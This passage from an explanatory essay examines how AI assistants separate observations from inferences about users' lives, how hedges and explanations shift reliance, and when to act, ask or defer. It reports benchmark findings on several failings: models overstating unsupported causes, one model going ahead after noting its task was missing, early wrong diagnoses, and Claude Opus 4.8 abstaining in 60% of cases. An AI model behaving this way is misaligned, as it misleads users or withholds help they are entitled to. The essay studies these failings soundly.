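A memory system could avoid some of these errors about causes by saving only the observations. It would keep one note about late coffee and another about bad sleep, without recording that one caused the other. The model might make the same wrong guess the next time someone asked, but it would base that guess on the observations and not on its earlier answer.

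## Telling users what was observed and what was inferred

Even when a memory system keeps observations apart from guesses, the assistant can still combine them in one confident sentence to the user. Zhu and colleagues found in an audit that explanations of students' unusual days often went beyond the data. They propose marking what the system observed, what it inferred and what remains unknown. In a more detailed version, an interface would show what the sensors recorded, what is missing, what the evidence weakly suggests and what the record can't establish.

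Zhu and colleagues also suggest checking each explanation for unsupported causes before the user sees it, and letting the user correct or annotate it. Corrections could be especially valuable because the user often has the missing fact. A student with a very low step count knows whether they were ill or had left their phone on a desk. They didn't test any of these ideas on users.

### What teenagers' messages show and how they felt

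Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, recommend nearly the same labels after comparing models' inferences with people's own accounts. Eighty American adolescents from a larger study of depression and suicide risk donated about 2.4 million private Instagram messages and completed eight questionnaires about the previous month. The researchers then had ten open-weight models predict the questionnaire scores from messages sent in the same 30 days.

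The models did best when they searched for everyday ways of expressing what a questionnaire asked about. The table gives the average results for this method. "Closeness" is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale. The correlation shows whether the models gave higher scores to the adolescents who reported higher scores.

| Questionnaire | Closeness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about mental health online | 82% | 0.38 |
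| Discrimination on social media | 87% | 0.31 |
| Bad experiences with peers | 92% | 0.27 |
| Social media disturbing sleep | 74% | 0.05 |
| Belonging | 76% | 0.05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83% | −0.14 |
| Support from friends | 69% | −0.22 |
| Problematic internet use | 74% | −0.23 |

Closeness can be high even when a model has no information about the individual. Suppose three teenagers score 1.5, 2 and 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, and a model predicts 2 for all of them. Its closeness is 92%, but its predictions don't show who has the highest score.

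The correlations are more informative. The top three questionnaires ask about things that can happen in a message, such as an insult or a conversation about self-harm. The others depend more on how the person felt, and the models did no better than chance at telling participants apart on those. With about 80 participants, the negative correlations may well be due to chance too. Even the best correlation, 0.38, accounts for only about 14% of the variation in scores.

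Ding and colleagues also examined 204 of the models' written reasoning traces, half from more accurate predictions and half from less accurate ones. One trace described friends listening and offering help, and the model predicted a support score of 3.8 for a participant who had reported 0. Another model inferred the maximum belonging score of 7 from affectionate emojis and shared activities, but the participant had reported 2. Models also treated missing evidence as evidence of absence. One found no message linking social media to anxiety or withdrawal, so it predicted a problematic use score of 0 for a participant whose score was 3.33.

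The participants' answers aren't perfect either. One model predicted 3.5 for talking about mental health, partly because the participant had replied to friends who disclosed difficulties, but the participant had reported 0. Ding and colleagues count this as the model's error, but the questionnaire also asked about friends' difficulties, so the participant may have forgotten those conversations or preferred not to report them. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers never read the messages, so they couldn't check whether the models had described them accurately. The models couldn't see the content of photos and videos.

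Ding and colleagues recommend reporting what was observed, what was inferred and what remains "unestablished". A system could report that friends offered help in several conversations, suggest that the person may feel supported, and add that the messages don't establish this. Before making a prediction, it would check whether the evidence identifies the right person and period and, where necessary, the person's feelings or the cause. If not, it could abstain or ask the person. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has evaluated these mechanisms.

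### An answer about afternoon tiredness with its parts marked

The format could have improved *REMI*'s plan for the tired software engineer, which ignored their note about energy dips after decent sleep. A labelled answer might look like this:

| Label | Answer |
|---|---|
| Observed | You average 5.5 hours of sleep, and you logged a foggy spell at 2 p.m. You also wrote that your energy dips between 2 and 4 p.m. "even if I sleep decently". |
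| Inferred | Short sleep is my best guess, because sleeping this little makes many people tired. Your note about decent sleep counts against it. Your lunch, a normal afternoon slump or a medical cause such as anaemia could also explain the dips. |
| Unknown | I don't know what you eat at midday, how long you sleep on a decent night, or whether you have had a recent blood test. |
| What would change this | If the dips continue through two weeks of longer nights, short sleep is less likely to be the main cause. If they come mostly after large lunches, food becomes more likely. |
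| Question | How many hours do you sleep on a decent night? |

The answer includes the question because the user's reply would change the conclusion. The user's note is weak evidence against short sleep if a decent night means six hours, and much stronger evidence if it means eight. The answer gives no percentage because the log provides no basis for one.

The "observed" row contains a log entry and the user's opinion of their sleep. The wording "you also wrote" distinguishes these two kinds of evidence, which matters because people can misjudge how well they sleep.

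Few people want a table every time they ask a question. The same answer fits in a few lines: "My best guess is short sleep, since you average 5.5 hours. But you also get these dips after decent nights, and I don't know what you eat for lunch. How long is a decent night for you?"

### Hedges in a medical quiz

Nobody seems to have tested this format on people asking about their own lives. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people answer factual questions with an assistant's help.

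In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants had no AI assistant. The rest saw answers based on Microsoft Copilot's, half of them wrong, and could also check links or search the web. In two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in an impersonal form ("It's unclear, but…"). The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

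| Group | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 78% | 65% | 74% |
| Assistant, no hedges | 89% | 33% | 64% |
| First-person hedges | 90% | 48% | 73% |
| Impersonal hedges | 89% | 40% | 68% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the assistant from 81% to 75% and raised accuracy by 9 percentage points. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the first person works better, but the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, which makes that conclusion less certain.

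The group without an assistant did best overall, mainly because the assistant was wrong half the time. If the assistant were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would get about 77% right without it, 83% with unhedged answers and 86% with first-person hedges.

The researchers attached the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was wrong. The hedges may have helped by making people more careful in general. In the first-person group, participants were right on 76% of the hedged questions and 74% of the unhedged ones, compared with 64% in the group that saw no hedges. They reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged questions and 23% of the unhedged ones.

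People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the assistant again, and one complained that it was "very non-committal". A company may therefore have a commercial reason to leave hedges out even when they help its users.

Wording also affects how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The figure for "It's most likely" was 84%, the same as for "I am sure it's". An assistant that tells someone their tiredness is "most likely" due to short sleep may therefore sound almost certain, even if the probability is only 59%. "My best guess" may be safer, although the paper reports no results for that phrase.

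### When explanations make wrong answers more convincing

Labelling what was observed and what was inferred makes an answer longer, and length can itself be persuasive. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the probability that a model's answers were right. Each person judged 40 answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. They saw the models' explanations but not the probabilities that the models had computed for their answers.

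Those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting mistakes.

Steyvers and colleagues also showed people versions that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's computed confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

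However, participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on those questions. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. A warning about a doubtful cause may be more useful to the software engineer than to someone answering a physics question, because the engineer knows what they had for lunch.

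*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested the objection that explanations raise trust in wrong answers. In the experiment, 308 Americans answered factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The AI assistant's answer came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. The table shows how often participants agreed with the assistant's answer.

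| The answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

The objection is correct that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. But they also made people more likely to accept right ones, and without sources, this effect was larger. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, participants were right about 48% of the time with explanations and 45% without them. Sources alone raised this to 53%, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources didn't help, because it increased agreement with wrong answers slightly more than with right ones. Participants clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time, though some said that just having links made an answer more credible.

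When the assistant was right and gave no sources, adding an explanation also reduced the share of participants likely to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28%. This would be a serious drawback for an assistant that depends on the user to supply missing facts, and it is a good reason to end a labelled answer with a question.

Participants did better when an explanation contradicted itself. For example, the wrong answer about Brazil was "yes", but the explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, so Brazil had only about half the total. Showing the software engineer's note about decent sleep beside the guess about short sleep gives the user a similar chance to object. A link to the note would be the equivalent of a source.

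Newer studies give mixed results on whether explanations make people more confident. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of the AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation in an experiment with about 200 people. The three groups showed no measurable difference in confidence and reported relying on the AI to a similar extent. Participants were slightly more confident when the AI was more certain, so they had noticed its level of certainty.

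### Marking every step

The three-way format labels each claim, but this extra detail may not make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or words shaded according to the model's uncertainty.

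Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays didn't increase agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step checked outside sources less, seemingly because they relied on the scores instead, even though the scores came from the same model that might be wrong. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues think this may be because the questions were so hard.

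The experiment can't establish that the level of detail caused the differences in results, because the displays also differed in other ways. For example, the steps appeared in a diagram, the words had a coloured background, and the uncertainty figures came from different methods. The experiment still gives reason for caution about the labelled format, because a user who sees the word "observed" may stop checking, even though the model may have attached the label to the wrong claim. The program could reduce this risk by filling in the "observed" row directly from the stored data and leaving the model to write only the inferences.

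### Whether hedges become noise

A hedge is informative only if it appears on a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time and hedges 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. A hedged answer then has a 63% chance of being wrong, and an unhedged one about 10%. If the assistant hedges 90% of its answers regardless of whether they are right, a hedged answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, the same as an unhedged one. A standard warning at the bottom of every reply is uninformative for the same reason.

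Participants in these experiments paid attention to hedges, but each experiment was short. Kim and colleagues' experiment took participants about 20 minutes, and the researchers note that people might behave differently after repeated use. The random hedges in that experiment seem to have worked partly as a general warning, so their benefit could fade as people got used to them.

Users would also need a way to learn whether the hedges were informative. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted to an assistant's reliability when they learned the right answers afterwards, but not in a second experiment without this feedback. People who ask why they are tired rarely find out for certain, so they may keep trusting a bad assistant or heeding hedges that mean nothing. It is therefore better for the developer to check the hedges against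 known cases, using the calibration methods described earlier, than to rely on users to discover the problem.

### Rules that developers set for themselves

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company's models should behave. Under the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, the assistant should express uncertainty when it matters to the user's decision, state its assumptions, and ask for clarification where appropriate. The spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should be calibrated and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

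OpenAI's document gives more practical guidance about missing information, while Anthropic's treats calibration as part of honesty. Neither requires labels that separate a user's data from the model's guesses. An assistant could follow both and still write "you are probably tired because you sleep too little" without saying whether the record included the user's sleep. Both documents are the companies' own rules, so a user has no legal right to an answer that follows them.

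### What the law requires

Data-protection law creates duties, mainly for inferences that a company stores. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. It gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them, to have inaccurate data corrected, and to have incomplete data completed, for example by adding their own statement. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data can include opinions and assessments about a person. A saved note reading "User is tired because of poor sleep" would therefore probably count as personal data, and it may get extra protection because it concerns health.

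A note that names poor sleep as the cause is harder to correct than a wrong address, because the user may be unable to prove that the note is wrong. Labelling it as a guess partly solves the problem, since "The assistant guessed that poor sleep was the cause" remains accurate even if the guess was wrong. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advises organisations to record such outputs as statistically informed guesses rather than facts, and to keep a record of where they came from. This is guidance on how to comply with the GDPR, which doesn't itself prescribe any labels.

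In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that existing law gives people too little control over what companies infer about them. They proposed that before making a high-risk inference, a company should have to explain why the data were an acceptable basis for it, why it was relevant to its purpose, and whether the data and methods were reliable. People could then challenge an unreasonable inference. The GDPR contains no general right of this kind.

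In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends explaining the underlying logic and data in plain language and pointing out relevant information that is missing. These recommendations aren't binding, and the condition applies only to software that claims the exemption.

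The exemption also doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. An assistant that suggests an earlier bedtime may fall under the FDA's lighter policy for low-risk wellness products, which doesn't require it to show its reasons. One that tells a user they probably have anaemia is closer to diagnosing, and the FDA could regulate it as a medical device.

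## Deciding when an inferred cause justifies action

Even when an explanation separates observation from guesswork, the user still has to decide what to do. In the invented figures for the tired person, short sleep had a probability of 59% and anaemia 8%. Whether those probabilities justify an earlier bedtime or a course of iron tablets depends on how much each would help if the guess is right and how much harm or inconvenience it would cause if the guess is wrong. Doctors often have to treat patients before they are sure of the diagnosis, and medical researchers have worked out a rule for when to do so.

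### When acting beats doing nothing

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the rule in 1975 and extended it to diagnostic tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). There are four possible outcomes, since the person may or may not act and the cause may or may not be present. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write their values like this:

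| | Cause present | Cause absent |
|---|---|---|
| Act | $U_1$ | $U_2$ |
| Don't act | $U_3$ | $U_4$ |

The benefit of acting when the cause is present is $B = U_1 - U_3$, and the harm of acting when it is absent is $H = U_4 - U_2$. If the cause has probability $p$, acting is better on average when $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)H$, which means

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

The right-hand side is the action threshold.

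Suppose an earlier bedtime gains the tired person 6 points if short sleep is the cause and loses them 1 point, for the shorter evening, if it isn't. Going to bed earlier is then worthwhile on average when the probability that short sleep is the cause exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. The estimated probability is 59%, well above that threshold, and the average gain is 0.59 × 6 − 0.41 × 1 = 3.13 points.

Suppose iron tablets bring a gain of 8 points if the person is anaemic (assuming any anaemia is due to a lack of iron) and a loss of 2 points, from the expense and stomach trouble, if they aren't. Taking the tablets without a test is then worthwhile only if the probability of anaemia is above 2/10, or 20%, and here it is 8%. Taking them would lose 1.2 points on average, even though iron would help more than an earlier bedtime if the person were anaemic.

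A miscalibrated probability changes this decision only when it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. If a model overstates the probability of anaemia as 30%, the same calculation gives an expected gain of 1 point, so the user takes the tablets. The true probability is still 8%, which means an expected loss of 1.2 points. Overstating the probability of short sleep as 90% would not cause such a loss, because the person should go to bed earlier even at 59%.

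### Testing before acting

A blood test would let the person take iron only if they needed it. With a perfect test, the average gain would be 0.08 × 8 = 0.64 points. Without it, the best choice is not to take the tablets, for a gain of 0, so the test is worthwhile if its cost and trouble amount to less than 0.64 points. It is worth more to someone who believes the mistaken 30% figure and would otherwise take the tablets, because it also saves them the expected loss of 1.2 points.

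Real tests make mistakes. If a test detects a share $s$ of true cases and gives a false alarm in a share $f$ of the others, acting on its result is worth

$$p\,s\,B - (1-p)\,f\,H$$

With 90% detection and 10% false alarms, this comes to 0.39 points. With 70% detection and 30% false alarms, a positive result would raise the probability of anaemia from 8% to 17%, which is below the 20% threshold. No result would justify taking the tablets, so the test is worth nothing for this decision.

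Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper defined two further thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold, the person should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, they should treat without testing. For a test that costs $c$ points, the two are

$$\frac{fH + c}{fH + sB} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{(1-f)H - c}{(1-f)H + (1-s)B}$$

If the better test carries a penalty of 0.2 points, the thresholds are 5% and 62%. The true probability of 8% and the model's mistaken 30% both lie between them, so the person should have the test in either case. When a fairly accurate test carries a small penalty, the model's probability can be quite wrong without changing the decision.

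### Several causes and a catch-all

The threshold compares one action with doing nothing. With several possible causes and several actions, each action $a$ has an expected value

$$\text{EV}(a) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,v(a, H_i)$$

where $v(a, H_i)$ is what the action gains or loses if cause $H_i$ is the true one. The sum includes the catch-all.

Some actions help whichever cause is true. If a short walk after lunch would be worth 2 points to anyone who is tired in the afternoon, its expected value is 2 without any diagnosis. That is more than the expected value of iron but less than the 3.13 for an earlier bedtime. In the earlier example, though, giving the catch-all a higher likelihood cut the probability of short sleep to 39%. An earlier bedtime would then be worth 1.73, and someone willing to make only one change should choose the walk. Since 39% is still far above the 14% threshold for an earlier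 bedtime, an action can pass its threshold and still be worth less than an alternative.

Engineers often prefer actions of this kind, such as undoing the latest configuration change before anyone knows exactly what went wrong.

The catch-all's values are harder to set than its probability, because nobody knows which causes it includes. The unlisted cause could be a poor lunch or a disease that gets worse every week. Setting a date to reconsider limits the harm from a wrong guess. For example, "Try going to bed earlier, and see a doctor if you're no better in two weeks" is a better plan than just suggesting an earlier bedtime.

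### Probable causes that make poor targets

Acting on a very probable cause can still be a mistake, because the benefit depends on whether the action would change that cause. If the person sleeps badly because of a new baby, an earlier bedtime might have only a one-in-five chance of working. The expected benefit when short sleep is the cause then falls from 6 points to 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, and the threshold for acting rises to 1/1.4, or 71%. At a probability of 59%, the earlier bedtime is no longer worthwhile, even though the model is right about the cause.

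Acting on a factor that merely predicts the outcome is worse still. Giving up late coffee would leave the diary-keeper with just as many bad nights, so it would have no benefit, and no probability could justify it. Treating a true cause can also hide a deeper one. Iron may relieve anaemia caused by slow bleeding in the gut, and the person would feel better while the bleeding continued.

Being able to reverse an action reduces the harm of a wrong guess, so the action can be justified at a lower probability. An engineer suspects that corrupted data took an online shop down, and considers restoring yesterday's backup. Say this gains 8 points if the guess is right and loses 20 if it is wrong, because it erases today's orders. The threshold for acting is then 71%. If the engineer first copies the live database, a wrong guess loses only 2 points, for the work of putting everything back, and the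 threshold falls to 20%, even though the evidence about the cause is the same. This helps only if someone notices that the action failed. A person who takes iron for a year without checking whether it helps gains little from being able to stop.

### Asking the user or checking a record

Many of the facts an assistant lacks are ones the user could supply in a sentence. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate whether a question is worth asking. Let $b$ be the assistant's current probabilities and $V(b)$ the expected value of the best action under them. A question $q$ with possible answers $y$ is worth

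$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

where $b_y$ is the set of probabilities after answer $y$. The assistant asks only if this exceeds the cost to the user in time and patience.

A question can be very informative about a cause and still be useless for deciding what to do. Suppose the tired person is asked how long they sleep on a decent night, and six hours and eight hours are equally likely answers. An answer of six hours raises the probability of short sleep to 88%, and an answer of eight lowers it to 30%. If the only choice is between an earlier bedtime and nothing, the question is worth 0, because 30% is still above the threshold and the person would go to bed earlier either way. If the walk is also an option, an answer of eight hours makes the walk the better choice, and the question is worth 0.45 points.

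Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative kept asking questions until the model's stated confidence passed a cut-off, which the researchers had to tune for each task. Their method needed no tuning, but it required a value for success (1 point for an animal, 10 for a disease) and a penalty for each question. An ordinary assistant would have to estimate both. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) proposes the same comparison between the value of asking and the value of acting now.

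The user sometimes doesn't have the information an agent needs. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes an agent that first identifies the source of its uncertainty. It asks the user if the user's goal is unclear, and looks for evidence elsewhere if the facts are in doubt. An engineer may not know whether a colleague changed a setting last night, but the change log will show it. The second source must be accurate and independent of the evidence the agent already has. A directory of everyone's true clearance eliminated the errors in Kwon's access experiment, but a sleep app that reads the same watch as the assistant would repeat the watch's mistakes.

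### Trying a change on one person

When no record can settle the question, the person can experiment. In an N-of-1 trial, one person alternates several times between making a change and not making it, usually in random order, and records the results. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid (2026), in *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, explain that a single switch isn't enough because people who seem to respond the first time often fail to respond the second time. Something else may have changed in the same week as the first apparent response.

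The tired person could divide six weeks into three pairs and toss a coin to decide which week of each pair gets the earlier bedtime. If bedtime makes no difference, there is still a one in eight chance that the early-bedtime week will be the better one in all three pairs. With six pairs, that chance falls to one in 64.

The method suits changes that work quickly and wear off quickly and completely. Changes in bedtime roughly qualify, but iron doesn't, because the body takes weeks to respond and then stores what it has absorbed. An engineer can't use the method on a server that failed only once, unless they can reproduce the failure on a copy.

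The American College of Cardiology's *Individualized Studies of Triggers of Paroxysmal Atrial Fibrillation* (2021) describes a large test of this approach. The 499 participants had an irregular heartbeat that came and went. About half ran trials of a trigger they suspected, most often caffeine, alcohol or too little sleep, and the rest only tracked their episodes. In the four weeks after getting their results, the first group reported 40% fewer episodes than the second, but their quality of life didn't improve significantly more.

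The trial also showed that a popular suspicion, in this case about caffeine, can be wrong. According to the American Heart Association's *I-STOP-Afib* (2021), alcohol consistently raised the risk of self-reported episodes, but caffeine did not. However, MDedge's *Alcoholic drinks stand out in novel trial exploring AFib triggers* reported no apparent link between the triggers and episodes recorded on a handheld heart monitor. People know when they have had a drink, which may affect what they notice and weakens the evidence about alcohol.

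Expectation alone can cause symptoms that begin when someone starts taking tablets and fade when they stop. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial of Statin* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of 60 people who had given up cholesterol-lowering statins because of side effects. Each was to spend four months on a statin, four on identical dummy tablets and four on no tablets, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 100, symptoms averaged 16.3 with the statin, 15.4 with the dummy and 8.0 with no tablets. Symptoms eased just as fast after stopping the dummy as after stopping the statin. Anyone who had simply stopped and restarted their statin would have blamed the drug, wrongly for most of these symptoms. Six months after the trial, half of the participants were taking statins again.

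A coffee drinker can get round this by having somebody else fill unmarked jars with ordinary and decaffeinated coffee, but someone who tries going to bed earlier will know they are doing it. The trial can still show whether the change leaves them feeling better, which may be all they want to know, but it is weaker evidence that short sleep was the cause.

### How well models choose between acting and asking

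Models are much less accurate when facts are missing. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), one Qwen model answered 58% to 69% of medical questions correctly from limited information and 86% to 91% from the full record. A model that asked good questions could close much of that gap.

Models often act without asking. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the description of an agent's task with "xxxx" partway through and let the model either ask what the task was or continue. GPT-5.6 Sol took an ordinary action in 81% of its responses in a simulated home, 37% in a simulated science lab and 95% in an online shop. The earlier steps were still visible, so continuing was sometimes a reasonable guess. But in some responses the model noted that the task was missing and went ahead anyway. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that GPT-4.1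 and GPT-5.5 asked about ambiguous instructions so seldom that the researchers couldn't tell whether the models asked at the right moments. When models did ask, their questions were nearly always specific to the confusing piece.

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested timing more directly. They split 1,050 published case reports into about 26 findings each and revealed the findings one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses. Three other models had marked the point where the evidence ruled out every diagnosis but the right one, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed.

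All nine models tested often answered too early or waited too long. The smallest answered too early in 99% of cases. Larger and newer models did so less, but they often kept waiting after the evidence was sufficient. Turning on extended reasoning made seven models answer too early in at least 94% of cases, and the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B's answers fell from 73% to 37%.

It can be right to answer before excluding every rival explanation. By the threshold rule, the tired person should go to bed earlier at 59%, long before anyone has ruled out anaemia. In these cases, though, the early answers were often wrong. When Feng and colleagues blocked answers until the marked point, accuracy in the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. A real assistant wouldn't know where that point was, so the result shows how much accuracy could improve with better timing, but doesn't provide a way to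 achieve it.

Their practical remedy, which did not use the marked point, gave the model a library of findings that distinguish similar diseases and called the model a second time to check whether the patient's record supported the proposed diagnosis over its rivals. Accuracy rose for all five models they tried. Claude Opus 4.8 improved most, from 34% to 85%, largely because it had originally given no answer in 60% of cases. The check therefore helped with excessive caution as well as haste.

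Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, added the option of deferring to a clinician. They showed three models a quarter, half, three quarters or all of each of 50 synthetic patient records, which made 200 situations. In each one, the models could diagnose, ask for one more fact, or defer. At least two models chose differently from the same evidence in 137 situations. Qwen 3.8 27B often asked, Gemini 3.7 Flash usually diagnosed, and GPT-5.6 Terra deferred more often than Gemini. At most one policy can suit a given set of stakes, so a company that switches models may unintentionally change how cautious its product is.

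Asking questions did not clearly help Qwen. It diagnosed correctly in 44% of 105 situations after a question it chose and in 38% after one picked at random from the same list, a difference that could be due to chance. The chosen questions mainly seemed to make Qwen more willing to offer a diagnosis. This fits the finding that models' questions become less relevant as a conversation goes on.

Yang and Wu also compared Qwen's results with a version that could only diagnose or abstain:

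| Result with two options | Situations | What changed with "ask" and "defer" |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 43 no longer ended in a right diagnosis |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 14 ended in a right diagnosis or went to a clinician |
| Abstained | 63 | 15 ended in a right diagnosis |

Overall, right diagnoses fell from 105 to 78, and wrong ones only from 32 to 30. These totals imply that 13 of the 14 rescued cases went to a clinician and that 12 new mistakes appeared elsewhere. However, the study's design exaggerates the loss of right diagnoses. In 25 of the 50 complete records, Qwen asked for another fact when none was left, and the study ended the case without a diagnosis. A real clinic could have told Qwen that no more information was available.

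### Missing numbers, delay and too much caution

Nobody knows that iron is worth exactly 8 points. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have made little use of the threshold model because its results often look implausibly far from what they do in practice, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that there is no agreed way to set a threshold. This is a serious objection to a program that prints "act above 14%", but less so for a person using the rule to organise a decision, because only the ratio of harm to benefit matters. A threshold of 14% means accepting six pointless changes for each one that works. Most people can say whether they would make that trade for an earlier bedtime, and a rough answer is enough when the probability is near 59%.

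Values differ between people, and an assistant can't infer them from symptoms. Djulbegovic and colleagues include them in the formula

$$P_t = \frac{RV \times H_{rx}}{RRR \times M}$$

$M$ is the risk of a bad outcome if the disease goes untreated, $RRR$ is the share of those outcomes that treatment prevents, $H_{rx}$ is the risk of serious harm from the treatment, and $RV$ is how bad the patient considers that harm relative to the outcome. If treatment halves a 20% risk and seriously harms 2% of patients, the threshold is 20% for a patient who considers the two equally bad and 60% for one who considers the harm three times as bad. At a disease probability of 40%, treatment would be justified for the first patient but not the second.

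Waiting for better evidence can also do harm. Peirce, in *On the Justification of Abduction*, imagines a commander who can win a battle only by taking a certain position at once. With time to scout, assuming that the position could be taken might be foolhardy, but without it the commander has to proceed on that assumption. The threshold rule can include delay. If waiting for a perfect test would lose $L$ points when the cause is present, acting immediately is better when

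$$p > \frac{H}{H+L}$$

If unnecessary treatment does 2 points of harm, and waiting a few days for a blood test might do an anaemic person 0.1 points of harm, they should take iron without waiting only if the probability that they need it is above 95%. In an emergency where delay does 30 points of harm, the threshold falls to about 6%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives real examples of low and high thresholds. Doctors may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

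Caution can also deprive people of useful ideas. An assistant that mentioned only causes with a probability above 50% would never mention anaemia to the tired person, who might then never have the blood test. Mentioning a possible cause, testing for it and treating it carry different risks of harm, so each needs its own threshold. Mentioning it usually does the least harm, although a list of twenty diseases can frighten people and send them for tests they don't need. An assistant that puts the probability of anaemia at 8% should say that it's unlikely and that a blood test would settle it, but shouldn't recommend taking iron.

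### Testing an improbable cause first

In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce argued that a hypothesis that takes two or three days to test should be tried before one that takes a month, even if the quicker one seems a good deal less likely. His reason was economy "of money, time, thought, and energy". Choosing a hypothesis to test is safe because abduction "commits us to nothing" and only puts the hypothesis on a list of cases to try.

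A little arithmetic supports him. Suppose exactly one of several causes is responsible, each has a conclusive test, and the person stops when they find the culprit. Testing cause 1 before cause 2 takes less time on average when

$$\frac{p_1}{c_1} > \frac{p_2}{c_2}$$

where $p$ is the probability of each cause and $c$ is the time its test takes. A three-day test should therefore come before a 30-day test if its hypothesis is more than a tenth as probable. Anaemia, at 8%, is about a seventh as probable as short sleep, so a three-day blood test should come before a month of experimenting with bedtimes. The person can of course start going to bed earlier while waiting for the result.

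Peirce went further and called it "a very grave mistake" to give much weight to how likely a hypothesis seems beforehand, because such judgments are mostly subjective. He made an exception for extreme cases, such as a man who claimed to turn lead into gold, whom he would have sent away without a test. The formula doesn't support giving probability so little weight, since halving a hypothesis's probability counts against it as much as doubling the time needed to test it. Peirce's exception matters more with language models, because they can propose implausible causes far faster than anyone can check them.

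Later philosophers have developed the distinction between pursuing a hypothesis and accepting it. *Rationally warranted promise* treats the decision to pursue an idea as a comparison of expected costs and benefits. Nyrup argues that the quality of an explanation is mainly a reason to pursue it. On that view, when a model produces an elegant explanation of why someone is tired, its elegance is a reason to order the blood test but not to start the tablets.
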